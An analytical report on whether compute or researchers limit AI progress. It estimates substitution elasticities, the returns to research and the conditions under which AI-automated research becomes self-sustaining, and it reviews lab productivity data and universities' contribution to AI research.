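The benchmark measures doubled much faster, every 2.5 to 3 years, and Douglas and Verstyuk could only suggest reasons why. The most important reason is that they assumed AI always used the same fraction of the country's computing power. That fraction had probably grown, since Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. Adding that growth to the formula shortens the predicted doubling time from ten years to about seven, which is still far longer than the benchmarks' doubling time. A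 doubling time of 2.5 years would require AI's computing power to double every six months. Training compute for leading models did grow that fast between 2010 and 2022, but the field's total computing power may not have, and with such fast growth the formula would no longer match the figures for papers.

An α of 0.20 is almost certainly too low for the companies that build the most capable models. Value added excludes services that a company buys from others, so a laboratory that rents all its chips would appear to use hardly any computing. Epoch AI's spending figures for Anthropic gave research computing a weight of 0.59. If α were that high, doubling computing power would raise output by 51 per cent and doubling staff would raise it by 33 per cent, which reverses the ranking.

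The Cobb–Douglas formula also assumes that adding researchers can raise output without limit, even if computing power stays fixed. With α at 0.20, a million times as many researchers sharing the same computers would produce 63,000 times the output. People who expect computing power to limit research would reject that result, so testing their view requires a more flexible formula.

### A formula that allows for bottlenecks

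The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form adds one more number, σ (sigma):

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort and γ (gamma) sets the relative importance of computing power. Researchers and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, and at 0 increasing one input doesn't increase research effort unless the other input also increases. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used Cobb–Douglas for its main results, then used the CES form to check how much they depended on that choice.

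Suppose that γ is 0.5, that K and L both start at 1, and that a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers but no more chips. If σ is 2, the exponent inside the brackets is 0.5 and

F = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10^0.5)^2 ≈ 4.3

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and

F = 1/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 1.8

| σ | Research effort with 10x the researchers | With 100x | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | none |
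| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 0.2 | 1.19x | 1.19x | 1.19x |

The parallelisation penalty reduces these gains further. If λ is about 0.4, as estimated from computer chess, a tenfold increase in researchers would immediately speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.8 if σ is 2, or 1.3 if σ is 0.5.

### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

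Their method relies on the large fall in the price of computing relative to researchers' pay over that decade. If the relative price halves and companies respond by using four times as much computing per employee, σ is 2. If they use only 41 per cent more, σ is 0.5.

In the first version of the model, the inputs are researchers and raw computing power. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

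The second version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. If those models need ten times as much computing power to train, so do the experiments, and the laboratory can run only a tenth as many with the same computing power. The estimate in this version is −0.10. Theory rules out negative values, but the margin of error easily includes zero, which would make researchers and experiments perfect complements. The two estimates differ because the price of a unit of computing fell, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose even faster than wages.

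Neither estimate deserves much confidence, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it had been constant, but any change over the decade would distort both estimates. The second would be affected most, because it uses the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research computing divided by training compute. Assuming a fixed fraction keeps that number constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

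The other data are also rough. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried, but calculating computing prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, although the margin of error includes 1.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They add that it is unclear whether laboratories need more experimental compute as their models get bigger, which is the assumption on which the two versions differ.

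### How much computing goes to experiments

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of it went to the final training runs of released models and the rest went to experiments. Epoch took the total from press reports and estimated the cost of the final run for each model released between April 2024 and March 2025.

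In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) define "experimental" computing broadly, including generating artificial training data and training models that a company never releases, as well as testing new ideas. They found that final runs also took a minority of research computing at MiniMax and Z.ai. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

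The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though companies that are behind can copy methods that others have already tested. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that copying doesn't spare them the cost of finding out what works.

As computing gets cheaper, its share of research spending should rise if computing power and researchers are substitutes and fall if they are complements. This shift is a better clue than the amount spent. Heavy spending on experiments doesn't show that the two are complements, because a laboratory would also spend heavily on computing if it were a cheap replacement for researchers.

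Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, a 1.8x increase. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.7x to 2x a year. If pay per person also rose, computing's share of the research budget stayed about the same or fell slightly, which would suggest a σ of around 1 or a little below. This is weak evidence because it covers one year and relies on a projection and a headcount that includes sales staff.

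### The argument from past growth

People who expect computing power to hold research back argue that new ideas are easy to come up with but take a lot of computing power to test. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test it on a model close to the size they plan to build. If they are right, ten times as many researchers with the same computing power would mostly spend longer waiting to run their experiments.

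Their critics reply that computing power has already grown far faster than staff without either becoming useless. OpenAI's computing power per employee rose about fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. If σ had been 0.5 and the two inputs had been equally important at the start, the elasticity of research effort with respect to computing power would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.17. That drop would have given OpenAI good reason to stop buying chips, but it plans to triple its spending on them.

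Participants in this debate roughly estimate that since 2012 the computing power used for experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold and the research workforce between a thousand- and ten-thousand-fold. If the two were strong complements, either adding researchers would have helped very little when computing power was scarce, or adding chips would help very little now. But researchers made rapid progress with the limited computing power available in 2012, and laboratories now compete fiercely for both people and chips.

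I find this convincing against a low σ for raw computing power.

This objection is much weaker against the version of the theory based on near-frontier experiments. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's computing power has grown about as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs, which grows 4x to 5x a year. A laboratory that could run a hundred experiments at 1 per cent of the size of its largest model can therefore still run about a hundred. Because the number of these experiments has barely changed, lopsided growth has not yet tested this version of the theory.

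That version also has an odd implication. A laboratory with OpenAI's chips but researchers who all worked ten times as slowly couldn't keep the machines busy, so if σ were close to zero, more chips would be useless to it. But the researchers could surely use the chips to search automatically through possible designs, or to run every test at a larger scale.

### Whether better methods depend on scale

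The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can find and use better methods without ever-larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed without each one. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of neural network that language models used before the Transformer.

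They then trained both types at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Everything else contributed 2.6-fold, and multiplying the three gives a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

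The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and their history stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training.

If the result holds, some of the progress credited to researchers came from computing power. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that keeps using one modern design and trains it with more compute each year. Its algorithmic efficiency rises 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Estimates of the returns to research that use an old model as the baseline may therefore be too high.

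A lack of computing power could also limit discovery. A method that works well only in large models looks unremarkable in a small test, so a laboratory that can run only small tests might discard it.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing.

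Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic groups already do. Data from a decade of rapid growth in compute can't show how well that search would go.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most progress at the frontier to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data. Algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so a company's own methods can matter much more than the shared ones.

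The best evidence on the other side is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, or on eight H100 chips. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew much faster, by 4x to 5x a year, so experiments haven't had to grow as fast as the models.

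Barnett counts every innovation equally, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains to just two. If the most valuable innovations also needed the most computing power, a cap on computing power that allowed half of all the innovations could still have prevented most of the progress.

### An experiment that would decide it

Cunningham and colleagues propose assigning staff and computing power to teams at random, and this experiment could measure σ directly. Some teams would get more people, some more computing power, some both and some neither. The laboratory would then compare how much each group reduced the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

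Doubling the inputs probably wouldn't be enough to tell a high σ from a low one. In the CES example, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 46 per cent if σ is 2 and by 33 per cent if it is 0.5. After the parallelisation penalty, progress speeds up by about 16 per cent in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. It would be hard to detect that difference among a few dozen teams.

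A tenfold change would give a much clearer answer, and the cheapest way to make one is to reduce computing power. Cutting a team's computing power to a tenth would reduce its research effort to 43 per cent of its former level if σ is 2 and to 18 per cent if σ is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues suggest adding labour in the form of AI systems, which would make a large increase affordable too. But the result might not apply to human researchers, and the AI systems would also need chips.

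The laboratory could also vary the size of the model each team's methods have to improve. If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, a team working towards a model ten times as large should slow down as much as a team that has lost nine-tenths of its computing power. If progress depends on raw computing power, the larger target should make little difference.

Laboratories unwilling to disrupt their research could instead use Cunningham and colleagues' survey of managers, asking what they would expect from doubling staff, doubling computing power, and doubling both. If managers expected little from either increase alone but a lot from the two together, that would suggest staff and computing power are complements. The answers would still be guesses, but they would come from people who decide every week whether to ask for another researcher or more computing time.

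## What changes when AI systems do part of the research

A laboratory can now get more research done without hiring, by paying to run AI systems that write code, start experiments and look for bugs. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of this work a day at the prices customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That comes to about $150,000 over 250 working days. An employee at Anthropic costs at least $1.2 million a year, enough to pay for that much AI use by eight researchers.

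When AI systems do part of the research, turning funding into more research depends less on hiring, where competition for the same people means that part of any new funding goes to higher pay. AI labour is available the same day, and it keeps getting cheaper. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* claims that the GPT-5.6 Terra model performs as well as GPT-5.5 on intelligence tests at half the price, which would let a fixed budget buy about twice as much work of that quality.

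Chips become the new limit on research, because AI systems doing research run on the same kind of hardware as the experiments they design. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips has to run fewer experiments to get more AI labour.

### Two feedback loops

AI labour also creates what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop. Researchers find a better training method, and the laboratory uses it to train a more capable model. That model does more of the research, so the next improvement arrives sooner than it would if people worked alone.

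Revenue creates another feedback loop. A more capable model earns more from customers, which pays for more chips and data. The laboratory uses these to train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower and leave it out of their main calculation.

A feedback loop doesn't necessarily speed up progress. Engineers have long designed computer chips on computers, yet each doubling of chip density has needed more people than the last. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up even when outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, stop growing. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, however, even complete automation may not lead to self-sustaining acceleration,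 because ideas could get harder to find faster than the machines improve.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In Charles Jones's model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is R^λ · A^(−β), where R is research effort and A is efficiency. Suppose that outside inputs stop growing and efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Ideas are now harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β per cent. But the better methods also produce a more capable model, which adds to research effort. If research effort rises by x per cent, the growth rate gains λx per cent. Progress speeds up if the gain is larger than the loss:

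(λ/β) · x > 1

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues split x into two parts, which gives their condition:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the ECI. They compare models trained with different amounts of compute and estimate that the ECI rises 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or 4.5 points when it doubles. They set the returns to research at 1. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, so one more ECI point must add about 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would be strong enough if switching to it made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

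Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on the middle term, so they worked out a generous estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI didn't speed up research at that time. For the present they use a survey in which Anthropic's own staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, a figure they consider very likely too high. Spread over 16 points, the gain is

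ln 4/16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent per point. The three terms multiply to 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, well short of 1. To reach 1, those 16 points would have had to multiply research effort by almost 12.

Even at 0.56, the loop would have a large effect. In the worked example where λ and β are both 0.5, efficiency growth falls from 3x to 1.7x a year within two years if a laboratory freezes its research effort, but only to 2.1x if it freezes staff and computing power while its AI systems keep improving. The loop would also make funding more effective. With this much feedback, permanently doubling the outside inputs would eventually make efficiency nearly five times as high, instead of twice as high, because each improvement helps produce the next.

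### What would change the answer

The result is sensitive to the returns to research, for which the estimates range from 0.64 to 2.10.

| Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 24% | 0.36 |
| 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 1.60 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

With returns of 2.10, the loop is already self-sustaining, but that value assumes that efficiency grows 10x a year. This is hard to reconcile with a response of 6.5 ECI points per e-fold increase in effective compute. If training compute also grows 4x to 5x a year, effective compute grows about 45-fold a year, and the ECI should rise by about 25 points a year. Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points. A response of 4.2 would fit a gain of 16 points a year, and it would lower the strength of the loop from 1.18 to about 0.76.

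Averaging over 16 points may hide a recent change. If the first eight points did nothing for research and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would be worth 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The fourfold figure could also be much too high, even if staff reported their productivity correctly, because it covers only people's work and research also needs computing power. If labour has a weight of 0.41 in research effort, as Anthropic's 2025 spending suggests, making labour four times as productive raises research effort only 1.8-fold (4^0.41), or less than 4 per cent per point.

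Several other assumptions are harder to quantify. The calculation combines AI labour, human labour and experiments into one total and assumes that progress depends on that total, whatever its mix. It uses returns to research estimated from a period of steady growth, which may have ended. It also assumes that better methods raise capability as much as additional training compute does. If the best methods work only in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better methods would achieve less once training compute stopped growing. The ECI is a general score, whereas the loop depends only on the abilities that improve AI, so a laboratory's research could speed up while its models improved little at anything else.

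Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the middle term from spending. Older studies of the trade-off between training and running models imply that one ECI point is equivalent to about 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. The effect on research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For the loop to become self-sustaining, this share would have to pass 51 per cent if the 30 per cent figure is right, and even a share of 100 per cent would fall just short if the figure is 15 per cent. No laboratory has published its share, and the trade-off estimate is out of date and combines results from two separate studies.

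### Adding revenue

All of this holds computing power fixed, although revenue from better models pays for more of it. Cunningham and colleagues derive a wider condition that includes revenue, but they leave its calibration for later work. A rough version is possible if data is left aside. Let y be the proportional rise in a laboratory's computing budget from one more ECI point. The money raises capability through larger training runs, and it raises research effort in proportion to computing's weight, about 0.59 at Anthropic. With returns to research of 1, the condition becomes

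0.56 + 6.5y + 0.59 × 6.5y > 1

which holds once y exceeds 0.042, or about 4 per cent per point. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 16-fold between the start of 2025 and August 2026. Even if the best models gained 25 points in that time, revenue rose about 11 per cent per point.

The formula implies that the revenue loop is already strong enough. But some of that revenue came from customers who were only just discovering what existing models could do, so better models don't account for all of it. The formula also assumes that a laboratory can turn revenue into chips without driving up their price. One company can do that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's supply, but the industry as a whole can't.

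### What the laboratories report

OpenAI has published the most detail on how much research work AI does. Before June 2026, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The 10% of users who used AI most each used more than $7,000 worth of AI work a day.

Most of the growth is recent. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's daily use rising from near zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model led directly to more AI labour, as the core loop requires. Epoch AI found in October that spending had recently doubled about every month, but this presumably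 relies on OpenAI's own figures, so it isn't an independent check. The pace can't last long, because another year of monthly doubling would bring the median to about $2.5 million a day.

OpenAI claims that internal coding's share of research compute grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so this one must have started at 1 per cent or less, but the current share can't be worked out from the growth figure alone. It could be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and the difference matters a lot for the spending calculation.

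These figures measure how much researchers use AI, which is easier to count than how much they gain from it. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. Agents mostly write code, give technical help and monitor training runs, and high-level planning is still a minimal part of their output. Their success rate rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier made these judgements, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, a safety report that accompanies the model, none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

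Anthropic's fourfold gain comes from a poll of 130 people on its workplace chat. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that the code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In another Anthropic study, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models. Anthropic sells these models, and nobody outside the company has repeated the comparison.

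### Checks from outside

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work, because a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that nobody would have built otherwise. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, across three versions of the value question. If research effort had doubled over the 16 ECI points instead of quadrupling, each point would add only about 4 per cent to research effort, and the strength of the loop would be 0.28.

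The survey took place outside the laboratories, but its answers are still self-reports. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about an earlier METR experiment.

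In that early 2025 experiment, AI slowed 16 experienced software developers down on average, but they believed it had sped them up. Their average estimate was off by 40 percentage points. This result is the best reason to distrust the fourfold figure, though the group was small and today's coding agents are far better than the tools those developers used.

Outside tests of whether AI can carry out research by itself have had mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas received high ratings compared with human ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026) let AI systems attempt four research projects autonomously and found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. In the companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they usually fail at complex debugging. The condition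 depends on how much one more ECI point adds to research, and nobody has published a controlled measurement of that.

### The case for acceleration with fixed computing power

In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson consider what happens once AI can do every task in AI research. Their example is an AI system that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such systems. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1. The model then reaches infinite progress after eight months, so it must stop being realistic before that.

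The dividing line is where the number of papers needed doubles, which corresponds to returns to research of 1. The other two terms in the condition drop out because AI does all the work and doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers.

The chips used to train a leading AI model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to replace researchers might be slow. If a system needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

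Their best guess for the returns is 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power wouldn't be growing. The starting estimates come from data, but the cut is a judgement, and so are the upward adjustments of up to twofold for improvements made after pretraining and up to another twofold for new capabilities. The final range includes values below and above 1, so it is a reason to take acceleration seriously rather than a forecast that it will happen.

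Progress could still be fast even if it is slowing down. If software efficiency first doubles in a month and the returns are 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. If the returns are 3, each doubling takes 37 per cent less time than the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

A new model can take months to train, which could limit how much AI systems speed up progress. Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, it could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. They also expect AI researchers to learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. The argument from small experiments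 is weaker if the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only in large models.

### The tasks that AI can't do

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the tasks left to people limit how much AI can speed up research. (Charles Jones, who devised the growth model, is a different economist.) He treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so very fast work on some can't make up for slow work on the rest. His example is economics, where a computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the subject hasn't advanced nearly as fast.

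In his main example, a third of the research budget goes on machines and two-thirds on people. If h is the share of today's human tasks that people still do, even infinitely productive machines can speed up research by at most

1/(2h/3)²

The square reflects two separate gains. There are fewer slow tasks left, and each of them gets more of the budget.

| Share of today's human tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up |
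|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25x |
| 25% | 4x |
| 50% | 9x |
| 90% | 225x |

The share of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. Jones suggests measuring this share with tests such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. In 2025 the best AI system could do 21 per cent of them. If AI could do the same share of all human research tasks, the maximum speed-up would be 3.6x. Newer models can presumably do more, but replicating a paper doesn't involve choosing what to study.

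These limits depend on how much a slow task holds up the others. Jones bases his main value for this partly on a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study compared teams of people, and AI may fit into research differently. He also allows for enormous gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as software design. AI research is partly software design, but its experiments take computing power, and even more capable researchers would have to wait for a given training run to finish.

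Eth and Davidson would answer that the limit disappears when h reaches zero, which is the situation they analyse. The disagreement is mostly about how soon AI can do the last few tasks. OpenAI's data suggest that it can't yet, since people still do nearly all the high-level planning and often have to rescue longer tasks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time.

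Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check its results easily, for example in making code use chips more efficiently. If training code gets 50 per cent of a chip's possible performance, AI can double that, perhaps very quickly, but no further gain is possible after that.

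## What universities and public research money contribute

Universities build almost none of the leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, companies and universities built five together, and a university built only one without a company. (Stanford HAI is Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Its list comes from Epoch AI, which looks for models that advanced the state of the art, had historical significance or attracted many citations.)

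Public research money can affect progress indirectly. Universities train researchers whom companies later hire, publish methods that anyone can use, and test AI systems independently of the companies that sell them.

### Training researchers

A doctorate usually takes around five years, so a grant that pays for new students in 2027 won't add qualified researchers until about 2032. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing 4x to 5x a year, it will be 1,000 to 3,000 times its 2027 level by then.

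| New AI doctorates in the US and Canada | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined a company | 280 | 278 | 288 |
| Stayed in academia | 79 | 103 | 145 |
| Total, including government jobs | 362 | 388 | 442 |

The number of graduates joining companies hardly changed, so their share fell from 77 to 65 per cent. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a brain drain from universities, but the drain may only be delayed. Universities expect postdoctoral posts, which are temporary, to grow faster than their other academic jobs, and some postdocs will presumably join companies later.

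Companies get most of the benefit of this training, although graduates get part of it through higher pay. The supply of new doctoral graduates is small compared with what companies want. Anthropic added about 3,300 employees in the year to September 2026. If 12 per cent of them were researchers, the same share as in its job openings, it added about 400 researchers, more than the 288 new doctoral graduates who went to work for companies in 2024.

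Companies must therefore also recruit from other fields, from other countries and from each other. The count of 442 covers a narrow group of subjects. In a wider group related to AI software, ten American universities alone awarded more than 1,100 doctorates in 2024. Nationally, 55 per cent of doctorates in that wider group went to people who weren't US residents, so visa policy may affect the supply of researchers as much as research budgets do.

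Universities can't expand this training quickly. The United States and Canada had about 6,700 academic staff in computing in 2024–25, and that number is projected to grow by about 6 per cent a year, to 7,500 two years later.

### Academics who move to companies

Companies also recruit people who already have academic jobs. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* followed 42,000 AI researchers through US Census records over two decades and found that the top 1 per cent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found a major shift of AI talent to the top technology companies between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of these companies more strongly than it predicted a move to an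 academic job, which suggests that academic peer review helps companies decide whom to hire.

*Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that researchers who leave for industry publish 65 per cent fewer papers a year and obtain 530 per cent more patents. The rise in patents starts from a low base, since the chance that a researcher patents anything increases by only six percentage points. A 2025 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, summarised in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive* (2026), found that these researchers' papers become less cited and less novel the longer they work in industry.

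When a researcher leaves a university for a company, other researchers lose access to some of that person's work. AI progress may still speed up, because a company can give a researcher far more computing power and use the results straight away. But rival companies have to rediscover whatever stays secret, which adds to the parallelisation penalty. The university also loses a teacher, and any resulting shortage of new researchers takes years to appear.

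### Publishing methods

According to Stanford HAI, academics wrote 68 per cent of AI publications in 2024 and company researchers wrote 11 per cent. Six of the 100 most-cited publications of 2024 came from industry, down from 17 in 2021. The industry count apparently leaves out joint papers, since Google alone had authors on seven of the 100.

Companies may be publishing less of their AI research without discovering less. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with industry authors at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers with industry funding has fallen 14 per cent since 2020, and suggests that large technology companies increasingly publish through their own channels.

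A published method can reach a company within months. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 6,500 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It also surveyed 229 first authors, whose median project took 123 days. About three-quarters of the papers had an academic as senior author. Few papers named a type of funder, but governments helped fund 85 per cent of those that did.

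Anyone can use the results, but companies with the most chips may gain the most, because the two most valuable improvements that Gundlach and colleagues identified work best in large models.

Both of those improvements came from companies. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind researchers published the rule for dividing compute between model size and data in 2022. But the Transformer relies on attention, a technique that academic researchers in Montreal published in 2014. Academic researchers also developed the LSTM, which the Transformer replaced. They published it in 1997, and it took well over a decade to reach widely used products. Crediting only the companies that took the last step understates what universities contributed.

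Academics now depend on companies' work too. Meta's open Llama models were the most widely used in the papers that Hao and colleagues examined. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that industry researchers preferentially cite industry papers, while academics cite work from both sectors. Papers that needed a lot of computing power also cited academic work less.

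Universities could help most by trying approaches that companies ignore, because they would duplicate less of what companies are doing. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews studies that found AI research concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, especially when companies take part. Funding rules may discourage universities from exploring other approaches. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, worry that universities are hiring staff and designing courses to match a few national priorities, including AI, because grants go to those areas.

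### Testing systems independently

Testing models has the shortest delay, because a university group can start work as soon as a model goes on sale. Hao and colleagues classified 32 per cent of the papers they studied as mainly empirical studies of existing models. Customers and regulators benefit from this work without paying for it, and developers learn about faults they missed.

Good tests can also speed up research by showing which apparent improvements are real. They don't always need much computing power, as Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments showed.

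Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Stanford HAI. Outsiders can test such a model's answers but can't repeat its training to find out why it works.

### How much computing power academics have

Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at a time. Of those surveyed, 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Hao and colleagues also found a median of four GPUs in the papers they examined, only 13 per cent of which dealt with pretraining.

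In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) looked for the fastest way to train existing models on academic hardware. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, had trained it on 64 GPUs in three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four GPUs could train the same model in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days.

Small groups could also have made some important discoveries, since eight H100 chips would have been enough for half of the pretraining innovations that Barnett studied. But those groups couldn't have checked whether the new methods still worked in the largest models.

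More computing power doesn't guarantee more influential research. Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between citations and the number of GPUs. Citations correlated more strongly with total processing speed, but well-equipped institutions also tend to have better reputations, which attract citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases its conclusion on papers at leading language-processing conferences.

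### Public programmes

The main American programme for sharing AI computing is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

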